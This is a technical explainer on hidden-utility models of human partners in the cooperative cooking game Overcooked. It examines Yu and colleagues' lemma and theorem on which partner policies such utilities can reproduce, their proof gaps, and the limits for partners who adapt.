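# Hidden-utility models of human partners in cooperative games: what they can represent and what they assume

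## What is a hidden-utility model of a human partner?

A hidden-utility model simulates a person who plays a cooperative game alongside an AI agent. The agent is trained to maximise the game's score, but the model assumes that the person maximises a private reward function, which may or may not match that score. Yu, Gao and colleagues proposed the model in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) to train agents to cooperate with strangers, after seeing an otherwise capable agent fail in a cooking game.

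### The kitchen with two soups

The game is Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it to test coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, which picks up or puts down an item depending on what is there. In their original version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The game has since become a standard benchmark. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

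Yu and colleagues added a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which offers two recipes. Three onions make a soup in 20 time steps, three tomatoes make one in 10, and either soup earns 20 points. But the tomatoes are so far away that the extra walking takes more time than the faster cooking saves, so the best plan is to cook only onions. A soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Two cooks can still do tolerably well if they both settle on tomatoes, but if they disagree about which soup to make, they can keep filling pots and earn almost no points.

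The agent that failed in this kitchen had trained with a set of simulated partners that had all learned to cook onions, so it learned only to fetch onions. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the agent added an onion and ruined it. The agent averaged 15.6 points a game, less than one soup is worth, when paired with a simple program that only carries tomatoes to the pots. An agent trained on partners with hidden utilities averaged 277.9 with the same program. The damage was smaller with real people, who had instructions to score as high as they could and were able to change their own plans. The onion agent averaged only 0.37 wrong placements with them, but it never added a tomato to a pot that already had tomatoes in it.

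The agent had succeeded by the standard of its training, because it had found the best way to play with the partners it trained with. We need some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory to explain what those partners lacked and how a hidden utility supplies it.

### States, policies and rewards

The *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, including where the cooks stand, what they are holding, what is in the pots and on the counters, and how much time is left. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each combination of a state and the two players' actions. In Overcooked, the *task reward* is the game's score.

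Players care about the whole game and not just the next step, so the quantity to maximise is the *expected return*:

J(π₁, π₂ | R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ) ]

This is the average total reward when one player follows π₁ and the other follows π₂, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.99, the value Yu and colleagues used, a soup served a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of a soup served now. A game built from these parts is a *Markov game* if the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions in it.

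A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest possible return against a given policy of the other player. Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose that, in a much simplified version of Distant Tomato, each cook chooses an ingredient once and both receive the following points (the numbers are invented).

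| | Partner cooks onions | Partner cooks tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooks onions** | 20 | 0 |
| **AI cooks tomatoes** | 0 | 15 |

Two cooks who both use onions are in equilibrium, and so are two who both use tomatoes, because a cook who switches from tomatoes alone drops from 15 points to zero. Both cooks would still be better off if they used onions together.

### Training partners without people

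*Self-play* trains policies by having them play each other, without human data. It has produced superhuman players of competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent prepares for the strongest opponent, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, the agent relies on its partner to play optimally. Their example shows an agent that aims for 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, because the human took the other branch.

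Another problem, besides mistakes, is that policies trained together settle on arbitrary conventions that outsiders do not share. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, treat this as the central difficulty of zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner never met in training. This report calls it *zero-shot cooperation*. In the card game Hanabi, for instance, agents trained together learned to use a hint about the colours red or yellow to signal that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not guess.

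The usual remedy is to train a varied set of simulated partners, the *partner pool*, then freeze them and train one final agent, the *cooperator*, to maximize its average task reward across the pool. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to do all the adapting. The pool stands in for the unknown population of people the cooperator will meet. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built their pool by running self-play 32 times from different random starting points and saving an untrained, a halfway and a finished snapshot of each run. The separate runs supply different conventions, and the snapshots supply different levels of skill.

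This method, Fictitious Co-Play, produced the onion agent. The partners in its pool differ in habits and skill, but self-play trained them all towards the same score. Half-trained partners don't add different goals, because they are only less skilled at cooking onions. A pair of tomato cooks could in principle emerge as a convention in the reduced game above, but none did in the actual kitchen. To get a partner who insists on tomatoes, Yu and colleagues changed the reward the partner was trained to maximize.

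### Noisy rationality

People also fail to choose the best action every time, and most models of human play allow for this with a rule called *noisy* (or Boltzmann) *rationality*. Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action: the return a player can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on. The rule is

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

so that better actions are more likely, and α sets the amount of randomness. Take two actions worth 10 and 8. With α = 1 the player picks the better one 88% of the time; with α = 10 the figure is 55%, close to a coin toss. As α shrinks towards zero the player becomes perfectly reliable. Some works write the same rule with β = 1/α, among them *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026), where a larger β stands for more consistent choices.

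The rule can describe optimal play as well as human error. Yu and colleagues derive it by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the player's ordinary reward, equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities. A player who maximises the sum chooses by exactly this rule. If both players do so, and neither can improve its own sum by changing alone, the pair is in a quantal response equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this as the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for noisy players; it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. The difference matters when reading Yu and colleagues because they define their game with ordinary returns but prove their main result with the bonus included.

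### The hidden-utility Markov game

Yu and colleagues define a two-player hidden-utility Markov game as ⟨S, A, P, R_w, R_t⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions available to each player, and P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions. R_t is the task reward, and R_w is the *hidden utility*, or hidden reward, which only the simulated human can see. The AI uses policy π_a to pursue R_t, and the simulated human uses policy π_w to pursue R_w.

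A solution is a pair of policies that satisfies two conditions:

J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π_w′ | R_w) for every alternative policy π_w′

J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π_a′, π_w | R_t) for every alternative policy π_a′

In words: given how the AI plays, the human could not get more of what the human privately wants by playing differently, and given how the human plays, the AI could not score more by playing differently. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the two players keep separate accounts. (In the printed definition the human's policy changes on the right-hand side of the AI's condition as well. That must be a slip, because the proof in the appendix holds it fixed.)

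If the partner in the reduced kitchen has a hidden utility of 10 for cooking tomatoes and 0 for cooking onions, whatever the AI does, then cooking tomatoes is always the partner's best response. The AI is still rewarded only for points, and with a partner who cooks tomatoes it earns 15 by cooking tomatoes and nothing by cooking onions. Only the tomato equilibrium remains, so training a pair of policies on these two rewards produces the partner that the pool lacked.

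The AI's condition contains π_w but not R_w, so to respond well the AI needs to know how its partner behaves, but not why. This is easy to learn during training, when the two policies play together repeatedly. It is hard with a new person, whose behaviour the AI has to work out within about one game.

In a hidden-utility Markov game, the AI gets no reward for pleasing its partner, although Yu and colleagues call their agent "assistive". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a game where only the human can see the reward, but there both players receive it, so the human has a reason to teach the robot what they want and the robot has a reason to learn. The AI in a hidden-utility Markov game cooks tomatoes with a tomato lover because it would score fewer points doing anything else. If its partner enjoyed covering the counters with dishes, the AI would have no reason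 to join in and would do best to score what it could around the clutter.

### What "non-adaptive" means

Yu and colleagues claim that a suitable hidden utility can produce any human policy that is "non-adaptive and consistent". A *non-adaptive* partner is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the history of play or the other player's identity.

Suppose a cook fetches a tomato whenever her hands are empty and a pot has room, and fetches a dish whenever a soup is ready. She is non-adaptive because she never draws a conclusion about her partner and acts on it later. She still responds to events, including her partner's actions when they change the state of the kitchen. For example, she stops fetching tomatoes if her partner fills the last pot.

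A cook might start with tomatoes, see the AI drop onions into two of his soups, and give up on tomatoes for the rest of the game. In another game, the AI helps him and he keeps using tomatoes. Both games can reach the same state, with the same positions, the same empty pots and the same time on the clock, yet he reaches for an onion in the first and a tomato in the second. No rule that looks only at the current state can describe him, so he falls outside the claim. Such a player is not unusual. Yu and colleagues themselves note that a player who has been told to score high may simply adapt to the AI.

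The AI cooperator, unlike the simulated human, has a memory. Its network takes the game so far as input, so it can distinguish a tomato cook from an onion cook.

### Three claims about hidden utilities

Someone who speaks of a partner's hidden utility may be claiming that people really are driven by one, or only that a model containing one can reproduce what people do, or that an observer could recover the utility by watching. These claims require different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

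The idea that a hidden utility drives people is a psychological claim. Yu and colleagues found that their human players differed in whether they favoured onions or tomatoes, which fits the claim but does little to establish it. Only 12 of their 60 volunteers played in Distant Tomato, and over 90% of the 60 had never played Overcooked before. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, so a beginner could easily choose it in the mistaken belief that it earns points faster. That player would still want exactly what the score rewards. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) provides better evidence that players care about something besides points. McDonald and Gonzalez let people adjust an AI partner in Overcooked by encouraging or discouraging it from delivering soups, putting onions in pots or plating dishes. Players found the partner more effective and more enjoyable when they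 could dictate its behaviour. They valued control, which the score does not measure, but this does not show that anyone maximises a fixed function.

The claim that a hidden-utility model can reproduce a partner's behaviour is mathematical, and Yu and colleagues proved it for non-adaptive partners. It assumes nothing about the partner's psychology. For example, the program that carries tomatoes to the pots has no desires, but it maximises a reward function that gives one point for each move the program would make and nothing for any other move. Similarly, a model that fits a person's play perfectly would be useful for training, but it would leave open whether the person has any such utility in mind.

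Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of whether a utility can be recovered from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the procedure, which is to assume a rule that links rewards to behaviour, very often noisy rationality, and use it to infer the reward from the behaviour. But many rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who cooks tomatoes may love tomatoes, may believe that tomatoes score better, or may be going along with an AI they expect to cook tomatoes. These people can look identical over a single game. Yu and colleagues had a version of this problem, because different hidden utilities kept producing near-duplicate partners that they had to filter out.

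### Sampling utilities and inferring them

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) draws hidden utilities at random instead of recovering any particular person's utility. It trains a partner for each draw and puts a selection of these partners in the pool. Each utility is a weighted sum of *event features*, which are counts of things that happen in the game. For example, in Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato can be worth 0, 10 or 20 to a partner, and delivering a soup can be worth 0 or −10. A partner with the −10 weight would rather leave the serving to someone else.

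Researchers still use the same technique to build test partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes simulated players with weights of −30 or 20 on events such as washing plates or delivering dishes. In its version of Overcooked, each player has at most three non-zero preferences, so that its leanings are few and recognisable. The agent under test meets these players only during evaluation, not in training.

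Villin and Dimitrakakis attempt the harder task of inferring the rewards of particular agents, including anti-social chefs in Overcooked, from demonstrations. They assume that each chef's reward combines the chef's own interests with a weight on the others' interests, which is positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful chef. The two parts are hard to separate when a chef is observed in only one fixed group, because a chef who obstructs a colleague might dislike the colleague's success or might just want the same pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore observe the same chef in several groups, since a guess about the chef's reward that fits one group will often fail in another.

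Sampling tolerates more error than inference. It succeeds if some partner in the pool behaves roughly as the new person does, even if the person's reasons are nothing like the sampled utility. A badly chosen draw mostly wastes training time, although Yu and colleagues found that leaving near-duplicates in the pool lowered the cooperator's scores in two of the three kitchens where they tried it. Inference has to get the reward itself right, because the reward is used to predict or guide behaviour in situations nobody has observed yet. Villin and Dimitrakakis built agents that were meant to be altruistic from estimates that had mixed up a chef's own interests with the chef's attitude to others, and some of the resulting policies worked against the players they were meant to help.

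## Can the model reproduce every strategy of a partner who does not adapt?

Yu and colleagues answer yes, based on Lemma 5.1. For any two-player game with a task reward and any policy π, there is a hidden utility R_w for which the hidden-utility game has a Nash equilibrium where the simulated human plays π.

The policy need not be sensible. The cook could cover the counters with dishes or choose an action at random at every step. But the policy cannot depend on the cook's memory of how the last soup went, because π takes only the current state as input.

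An equilibrium has one condition for each player, and the AI's condition is easy to meet. If we hold the human's policy π fixed, the AI faces a one-player problem with finitely many states and actions, and every such problem has an optimal policy, π_a. We then need to find an R_w under which π is a best response to π_a. How hard this is depends on whether π has to be the only best response or can be one of several.

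### A utility of zero

If R_w is zero everywhere, every policy gives the human zero reward, so none does better than π, and (π_a, π) is a Nash equilibrium. This choice of R_w is enough to prove the lemma as Yu and colleagues state it.

But every other policy is also a best response under the same utility. For a player who cares about nothing, cooking onions, cooking tomatoes and standing still are all equally good, so a partner trained on this utility would have no reason to become a tomato cook.

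The zero solution also arises when people search for rewards that fit a given behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions constant rewards as a pathological case because they make all actions optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes a search for a reward that ranks policies in a chosen order, and excludes the zero reward by requiring a better policy to outscore a worse one by some minimum margin. The lemma has no such requirement, so to get anything useful from it, we need a utility that makes π the only best response.

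### Paying for the prescribed action

This is simple if π is deterministic, meaning it prescribes a single action in each state. Let R_w be 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. A player who always follows π receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. A player who deviates at any step loses that step's reward and can't make it up later, because no step gives more than 1.

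So π is the only best response, except that other best responses may differ from it in states the game never reaches. This holds no matter how the AI plays, because the reward depends only on the human's own action.

The reward for the prescribed action should be the same in every state. Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive rewards would work, but unequal rewards can fail in a game with more than one step. If the prescribed action earned 100 points next to the serving area and 1 point everywhere else, a cook whose policy kept her at the onion crate could score more by deviating from it for a few steps to walk to the serving area.

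### Why random policies are harder

Suppose that whenever a cook's hands are empty, she picks up a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time. (We can treat each pick-up as a single action.) With ordinary returns, no R_w makes this mixture her only best response. If R_w makes one ingredient worth more than the other, she should pick up that ingredient every time. If the two are worth the same, 80/20 is a best response, but so is any other mixture.

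*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A reward determines which actions are optimal in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal, regardless of how often it uses each one. For instance, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Games partly avoid this problem, because players sometimes randomise to avoid being predictable. In the reduced kitchen, two onion cooks score 20, two tomato cooks score 15 and a mismatch scores nothing. Suppose the partner wants to use whichever ingredient the AI is not using. The AI wants to match, so neither can settle on one ingredient, and in the only equilibrium both choose at random. But the partner's proportions must leave the AI indifferent between its two options, which happens when the partner cooks onions 3/7 of the time (20 × 3/7 = 15 × 4/7).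 The task reward fixes that proportion, so no hidden utility can produce an 80/20 split in a game with a unique equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for a player who also receives the entropy bonus from the discussion of noisy rationality. Because the bonus rewards unpredictability at every step, a mixture of actions can score higher than any single action, but the bonus also changes the player's objective. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and list rewards with such a bonus as a separate kind. They prove that such rewards can express tasks that even reward machines, which extend ordinary rewards with a simple memory, cannot.

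### A utility for the cook who mixes

With the bonus in place, the following utility is enough:

R_w(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

To see why, suppose the player uses some policy d, which may or may not be π. In state s, the average reward and the bonus add up to

Σ d(a | s) α log π(a | s) − α Σ d(a | s) log d(a | s) = −α Σ d(a | s) log[ d(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

where each sum runs over the actions. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if d and π agree. The player therefore cannot get more than zero in any state, and gets exactly zero in every state by following π. Any departure from π costs something at once, and no later state can repay it. So π is the only best response, again leaving aside states that never occur.

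For the 80/20 cook with α = 1, a tomato has utility log 0.8 = −0.22 and an onion has utility log 0.2 = −1.61. The table shows the utility she would get from different mixtures.

| Chance of picking a tomato | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |
| 0% | −1.61 | 0.00 | −1.61 |

Always taking tomatoes would give her the highest reward but no bonus. A 50/50 split would give her the largest bonus, but she would pick too many onions. The total of reward and bonus is highest when she takes tomatoes 80% of the time and onions 20%.

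Only the difference between the two utilities, 1.39, affects her choices. It is the natural logarithm of 4, because she picks tomatoes four times as often as onions. Adding 2 to both utilities would leave her choices unchanged, so the negative values do not mean that she dislikes both ingredients. The difference needed to produce a given split is proportional to the noise α. The tomato lover in the reduced kitchen, with a hidden utility of 10 for tomatoes and 0 for onions, would also choose tomatoes 80% of the time if α were about 7.2.

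With the log utility, π is the human's only best response to any AI policy, so the human plays π in every equilibrium of the game, while the lemma requires this in only one. We can then choose π_a as the AI's best response to π.

However, the log utility only restates the policy in a different notation, and it contains nothing we would normally call a goal. Under it, every state is worth exactly zero to the player, who therefore has no reason to prefer one state to another and nothing to plan for. Such a player crosses the kitchen because each step has the highest utility of any action in its state, not because there are tomatoes at the other end.

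### The general formula

Other utilities produce the same policy and do give the player something to plan for. Let V(s) be the most that the player can expect from state s onwards, counting both rewards and bonuses. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = R_w(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

where s′ is the next state. The expectation covers the AI's moves as well as chance, because Yu and colleagues hold the AI's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment. The best response follows the rule of noisy rationality, which we can write as

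π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s). If we substitute this into the first equation and rearrange, we get

R_w(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

So every utility that makes π the best response must have this form. The reverse also holds: we can choose any function V, and the formula will give a utility that produces π. Consider what the two new terms add to the player's return over a whole game:

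V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − …

Everything cancels except V(s₀), the value of the starting state. The new terms change the return of every policy by the same amount, so they cannot change which policy is best. If the game has a time limit, as Overcooked does, V must be zero when the time runs out, or the last term will not cancel. (If there is a final reward, V must equal that reward instead.)

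Cao and colleagues prove this result, for any choice of V, for problems with finitely many states and actions. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for continuous states and confirm that only utilities of this form are compatible with the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also differ freely in situations the policy never reaches. Yu and colleagues reach the same family by choosing the reward for the most likely action in each state, working out V from it, and then filling in the rewards for the other actions.

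Suppose that holding a tomato has V = 5, while holding an onion and having empty hands both have V = 0. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives the cook a reward of −0.22 − 4.95 = −5.17 for picking up a tomato and −1.61 for picking up an onion. The tomato has the lower immediate reward, but she still picks it 80% of the time because it leads to a state where she expects to do better. The freedom to choose V does not affect the lemma, which needs only one utility that works, but it is a serious obstacle to inferring her utility from her choices.

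A utility with a changing V can also depend on the AI's policy. The term E[V(s′)] is an average over the AI's moves, so a utility calculated for one AI policy may not produce π alongside another. The definition of the game lets R_w depend on the AI's action too, so we can fix this by using the expected V for each pair of human and AI actions instead of the average. The terms then cancel for any AI.

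### Gaps between the lemma and its proof

The lemma refers to a Nash equilibrium, but because of the entropy bonus the proof constructs a quantal response equilibrium. Without the bonus, the 80/20 cook, with utilities of −0.22 and −1.61, would take a tomato every time. The constructed utility therefore does not satisfy the lemma as stated, except in special cases. The lemma is still true because the zero utility satisfies it, but the proof establishes a different and more useful result.

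The partners that Yu and colleagues trained were probably not very random. They gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01, while the weights on game events went up to 20. A partner who prefers tomatoes by several points will almost never pick an onion at that level of noise.

With finite utilities, the model also cannot exactly reproduce a partner who never takes a certain action, because the bonus makes the best response give every action some chance, as both Cao and colleagues and *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) point out. An action with zero probability would need an infinitely negative reward, since the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Yu and colleagues assume at the start of their appendix that rewards are bounded, so strictly speaking their proof leaves out every deterministic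 partner, including the simple program that carries tomatoes to the pots.

This hardly matters in practice. The required reward falls only with the logarithm of the probability, so with α = 1 a reward of −13.8 is enough to reduce an action's probability to one in a million. In games of 400 steps, the length Yu and colleagues used, a modeled partner with one forbidden action would take that action about once in 2,500 games.

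A different bonus removes the problem altogether. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the reward formula from entropy to other smooth functions of the policy that have a single best point. One such function is a penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities, which also discourages the player from putting everything on one action. Now let

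R_w(s, a) = α π(a | s) − (α/2) Σ π(b | s)²

where the sum runs over all actions b. A player who uses policy d then gets −(α/2) Σ (d(a | s) − π(a | s))² in state s, which is zero if d equals π and negative otherwise. With α = 1, the 80/20 cook gets 0.46 for a tomato, −0.14 for an onion and −0.34 for anything she never does. All of these are finite, so the argument now covers every policy, deterministic ones included. (The same work warns that deterministic players do not fit its setting, but its concern is to recover the reward they really have. Here we need only a reward that would produce the same behaviour.) The price is that the partner no longer follows the usual rule of noisy rationality.

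### From one partner to a population

The lemma covers one partner at a time, but a cooperator will meet different people. Theorem 5.1 extends the result to a population. Let P_H be the distribution of policies among the people the cooperator will meet. For any tolerance ε, there is a distribution of hidden utilities such that a cooperator that plays optimally with partners drawn from it will score, on average, within ε of the best possible result with partners drawn from P_H.

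The proof first rounds the probabilities in each policy to multiples of 1/K, where K is a large whole number. With K = 10, for example, a cook who picks tomatoes 83% of the time is treated as picking them 80% of the time. This replaces infinitely many policies with a finite list, and no probability needs to change by more than |A|/K, where |A| is the number of actions.

Rounding a partner changes the score only a little. At each step, the rounded partner acts differently from the real one with a probability of at most |A|/K. Once they have acted differently, the rest of the game can differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The first difference could come at any step, and adding up these possibilities brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The total change is at most

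2 |A| R_max / ( K (1 − γ)² )

Next, Yu and colleagues use the lemma to give each rounded policy its own hidden utility. They set the probability of each utility to the share of people whose policies round to the corresponding policy. Drawing a utility from this distribution is then the same as picking a random person and rounding their policy.

The rounding error counts twice in the comparison, because it can make the trained cooperator look better than it is and the ideal cooperator look worse. To keep the total within ε, we need

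K ≥ 4 |A| R_max / ( ε (1 − γ)² )

Overcooked has 6 actions, and a soup is worth 20 points. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of one point, K must be at least 4 × 6 × 20 / 0.01² = 4,800,000 for the theorem to apply. At that resolution, there are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to divide the probability among the six actions in a single state. K is this large mostly because of the long horizon, and would only have to be 48,000 if γ were 0.9. The bound covers the worst case, so a much coarser grid might work just as well in an actual Overcooked kitchen, but the theorem does not show this. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with hidden utilities for each kitchen and kept 18 of them.

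The theorem avoids the problem of actions that are never taken. On the usual reading of the notation, the lowest level on the grid is 1/K rather than zero, so every rounded policy gives every action a nonzero probability and the log formula applies. Even with 4.8 million levels, the lowest reward required is only −15.4 when α = 1.

A more serious limitation is that the distribution of utilities comes from P_H, which nobody knows. The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists but gives no way to find it. If we knew P_H, we could train the cooperator directly on the rounded policies, without using utilities. The proof uses utilities only to label the policies on the list, so serial numbers would work equally well.

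### The price of a searchable set of utilities

An unrestricted utility takes more numbers to specify than a policy, so Yu and colleagues' claim that a distribution over utilities can be much simpler than a distribution over policies cannot be true of utilities in general. A utility R_w(s, a) has one number for every combination of state and action, or |S||A| in all. A policy needs only |S|(|A| − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. In Overcooked, that makes six numbers per state for a utility and five for a policy. As Cao and colleagues note, the extra number in each state corresponds to the free value V(s). If the utility also depends on the AI's action, the count rises to 36 per state.

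Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) achieves this simplification by using few event features and allowing each weight only two or three values. In the three onion-only kitchens, six weights give 216 possible combinations. Distant Tomato has 11 weights and 34,992 combinations, still few enough for a random search to find a variety of partners. One of the weights, either 0 or 1, applies to the task reward, so some partners are rewarded for the score as well as for their private preferences.

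The proof of the lemma does not apply to this smaller set because it requires setting the reward for every action in every state separately, which is impossible with only a few weights.

HSP cannot reproduce some policies with any choice of event weights. Suppose a cook paces between two neighbouring floor tiles, always stepping from one to the other, while the AI is busy elsewhere and acts the same way whichever tile she is on. HSP's events cover picking up, putting down, cooking and delivering, but not movement. Stepping and standing still therefore earn her the same immediate reward, so she can prefer one only because of where it leaves her. To prefer stepping on both tiles, she would have to value each tile more than the other at the same moment of the game, which is impossible. Adding noise to her choices does not help, because she still cannot be more likely to step than to stand still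 on both tiles. A utility that is not restricted to these events can produce the pacing by rewarding each step.

Few people would play like that, but the same limitation affects more likely habits. A tidy player might keep one pot for onions and another for tomatoes. HSP has an event for placing a tomato in a pot, but the event does not record which pot. A partner trained by HSP might still separate the ingredients because of the layout or the way the AI plays, but no weight represents a preference for doing so.

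Adding events, such as a separate count for each pot, would let the model represent more strategies. But each new event makes the search larger, and someone who knows the game has to think of it first. Yu and colleagues list this need for knowledge of the game among the method's limitations. With an event for every combination of state and action, the model could represent every policy again, but it would also need |S||A| weights again.

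The values allowed for each weight also limit which partners the model can represent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* sets the weight on the task reward to either 0.1 or 1 in its version of Overcooked. This excludes partners who are completely indifferent to the score, whom HSP allows.

### Writing the policy directly

The log formula is little help in designing a partner with a particular behaviour. It turns a policy into a utility, so the designer must already have the policy, and might as well use that as the partner. Designers usually start with a rough description, such as "fetches onions and leaves the rest to others", and have to guess a reward that will produce that behaviour.

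Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, tested how well this works when a language model does the guessing. They turned written descriptions of behaviour into partners in two ways. In the first, the language model wrote a reward function and the researchers trained a partner on it. In the second, it wrote the policy itself as a short program and revised it after feedback on how the program had played. The same language model then judged, from screenshots and records of play, whether each game matched the description. On average across four environments, the programs matched in 66% of games and the trained partners in 43%. In Overcooked the figures were 63% and 41%. The gap was widest in a foraging game where agents have to collect food together, at 61% and 13%.

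These results are consistent with the lemma. Whenever a non-adaptive policy could satisfy a description, some utility would have produced a matching partner, but the language model often failed to find it. The programs' advantage may come partly from the rounds of revision, and a language model can make mistakes when it judges its own work. But in all four environments, cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher with unfamiliar scripted partners than cooperators trained with the reward-based partners. Teiletche and colleagues did not test either kind of cooperator with people.

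## What happens when the partner adapts?

Lemma 5.1 applies to a partner whose actions depend only on the current state, but people can violate this assumption. A cook may react to earlier moves, like the one who gave up on tomatoes after the AI spoiled two of his soups. Another may follow one rule throughout each game but change it between games as she learns what works with this partner. A cook's preferences may also change, as when someone who liked making tomato soup stops caring about it after an hour beside an AI that only fetches onions.

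As stated, the lemma covers none of these people. The cook who reacts takes different actions in the same state, so no policy π(a | s) describes him. The cook who learns does have a policy in each game, and the lemma supplies a utility for each policy, but nothing links these utilities, so the one for her first game can't be used to predict how she will play her fifth. The cook whose preferences change would need a new R_w partway through, but the game's definition fixes R_w in advance.

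A partner whose behavior changes only with the clock is still non-adaptive, because the time left is part of the state. An example is a cook who always turns to onions in the last minute.

### A cook who copies

Suppose a person and an AI play many rounds of the reduced kitchen. In each round they choose an ingredient at the same time and score the usual 20 points if both use onions or 15 if both use tomatoes. Every round starts in the same state, with empty hands and empty pots. The person copies the ingredient the AI used in the previous round, and the AI alternates between onions and tomatoes.

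| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | onion | tomato | onion | tomato | onion |
| **Cook** | (no move to copy) | onion | tomato | onion | tomato |

A model that remembers one round predicts all the cook's choices from round 2 onwards. A memoryless model must give onions the same probability p in every round. The memoryless model is right with probability p when he uses onions and 1 − p when he uses tomatoes. He uses each equally often, so it is right half the time on average, whatever p is.

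Adding the round number to the state allows a rule that fits only this AI. The rule "onions in even rounds, tomatoes in odd rounds" fits the table perfectly, but it would be wrong in every round if the AI started with a tomato instead.

The error can also lead the AI to play badly. Suppose the AI and the copying cook have both cooked tomatoes from the beginning, so he looks exactly like someone who loves tomatoes. If he did love them, the AI should keep cooking tomatoes, for 15 points a round. But because he copies, the AI should switch to onions. It loses 15 points in the first round after the switch, when the ingredients don't match, and gains 5 points in every later round because he follows. It breaks even in the fourth round and is ahead from the fifth.

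A cooperator has no reason to try leading its partner if none of its training partners would follow. The partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) can't follow by remembering what the cooperator did, because Yu and colleagues trained them as simple networks without memory.

### Putting the history into the state

The standard fix is to enlarge the state. If the state records which ingredient the AI used last, copying is an ordinary policy in which the cook uses onions in one state and tomatoes in the other. The proof of the lemma requires only that the number of states be finite, so it also works for the enlarged game. A utility of 1 for copying and 0 for anything else makes copying the cook's only best response.

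The same method works for anyone whose actions depend on what happened earlier in the game, as long as the state includes that full history. For the cook who learns between games, the state must also include the history of earlier games, and the lemma then applies to the whole series as if it were one long game.

Including the history in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the game. Overcooked has 36 joint actions per step, so ten steps allow 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, histories. For a game of 400 steps, the number of histories has more than 600 digits. An unrestricted utility would need a value for each action after each history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues mention this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards defined on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

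A model built for one task can be far smaller. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) modelled a person and a robot who carry a table through a door and must agree which of them goes first. They assumed that people remember only which of the two strategies each side followed in the last few steps. With three steps of memory, the observable part of their model has 734 states. For the copying cook, a single bit is enough. But the designer of such a model has to know what the person keeps track of, just as the designer of HSP has to know which events the person might care about.

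### Keeping to a convention

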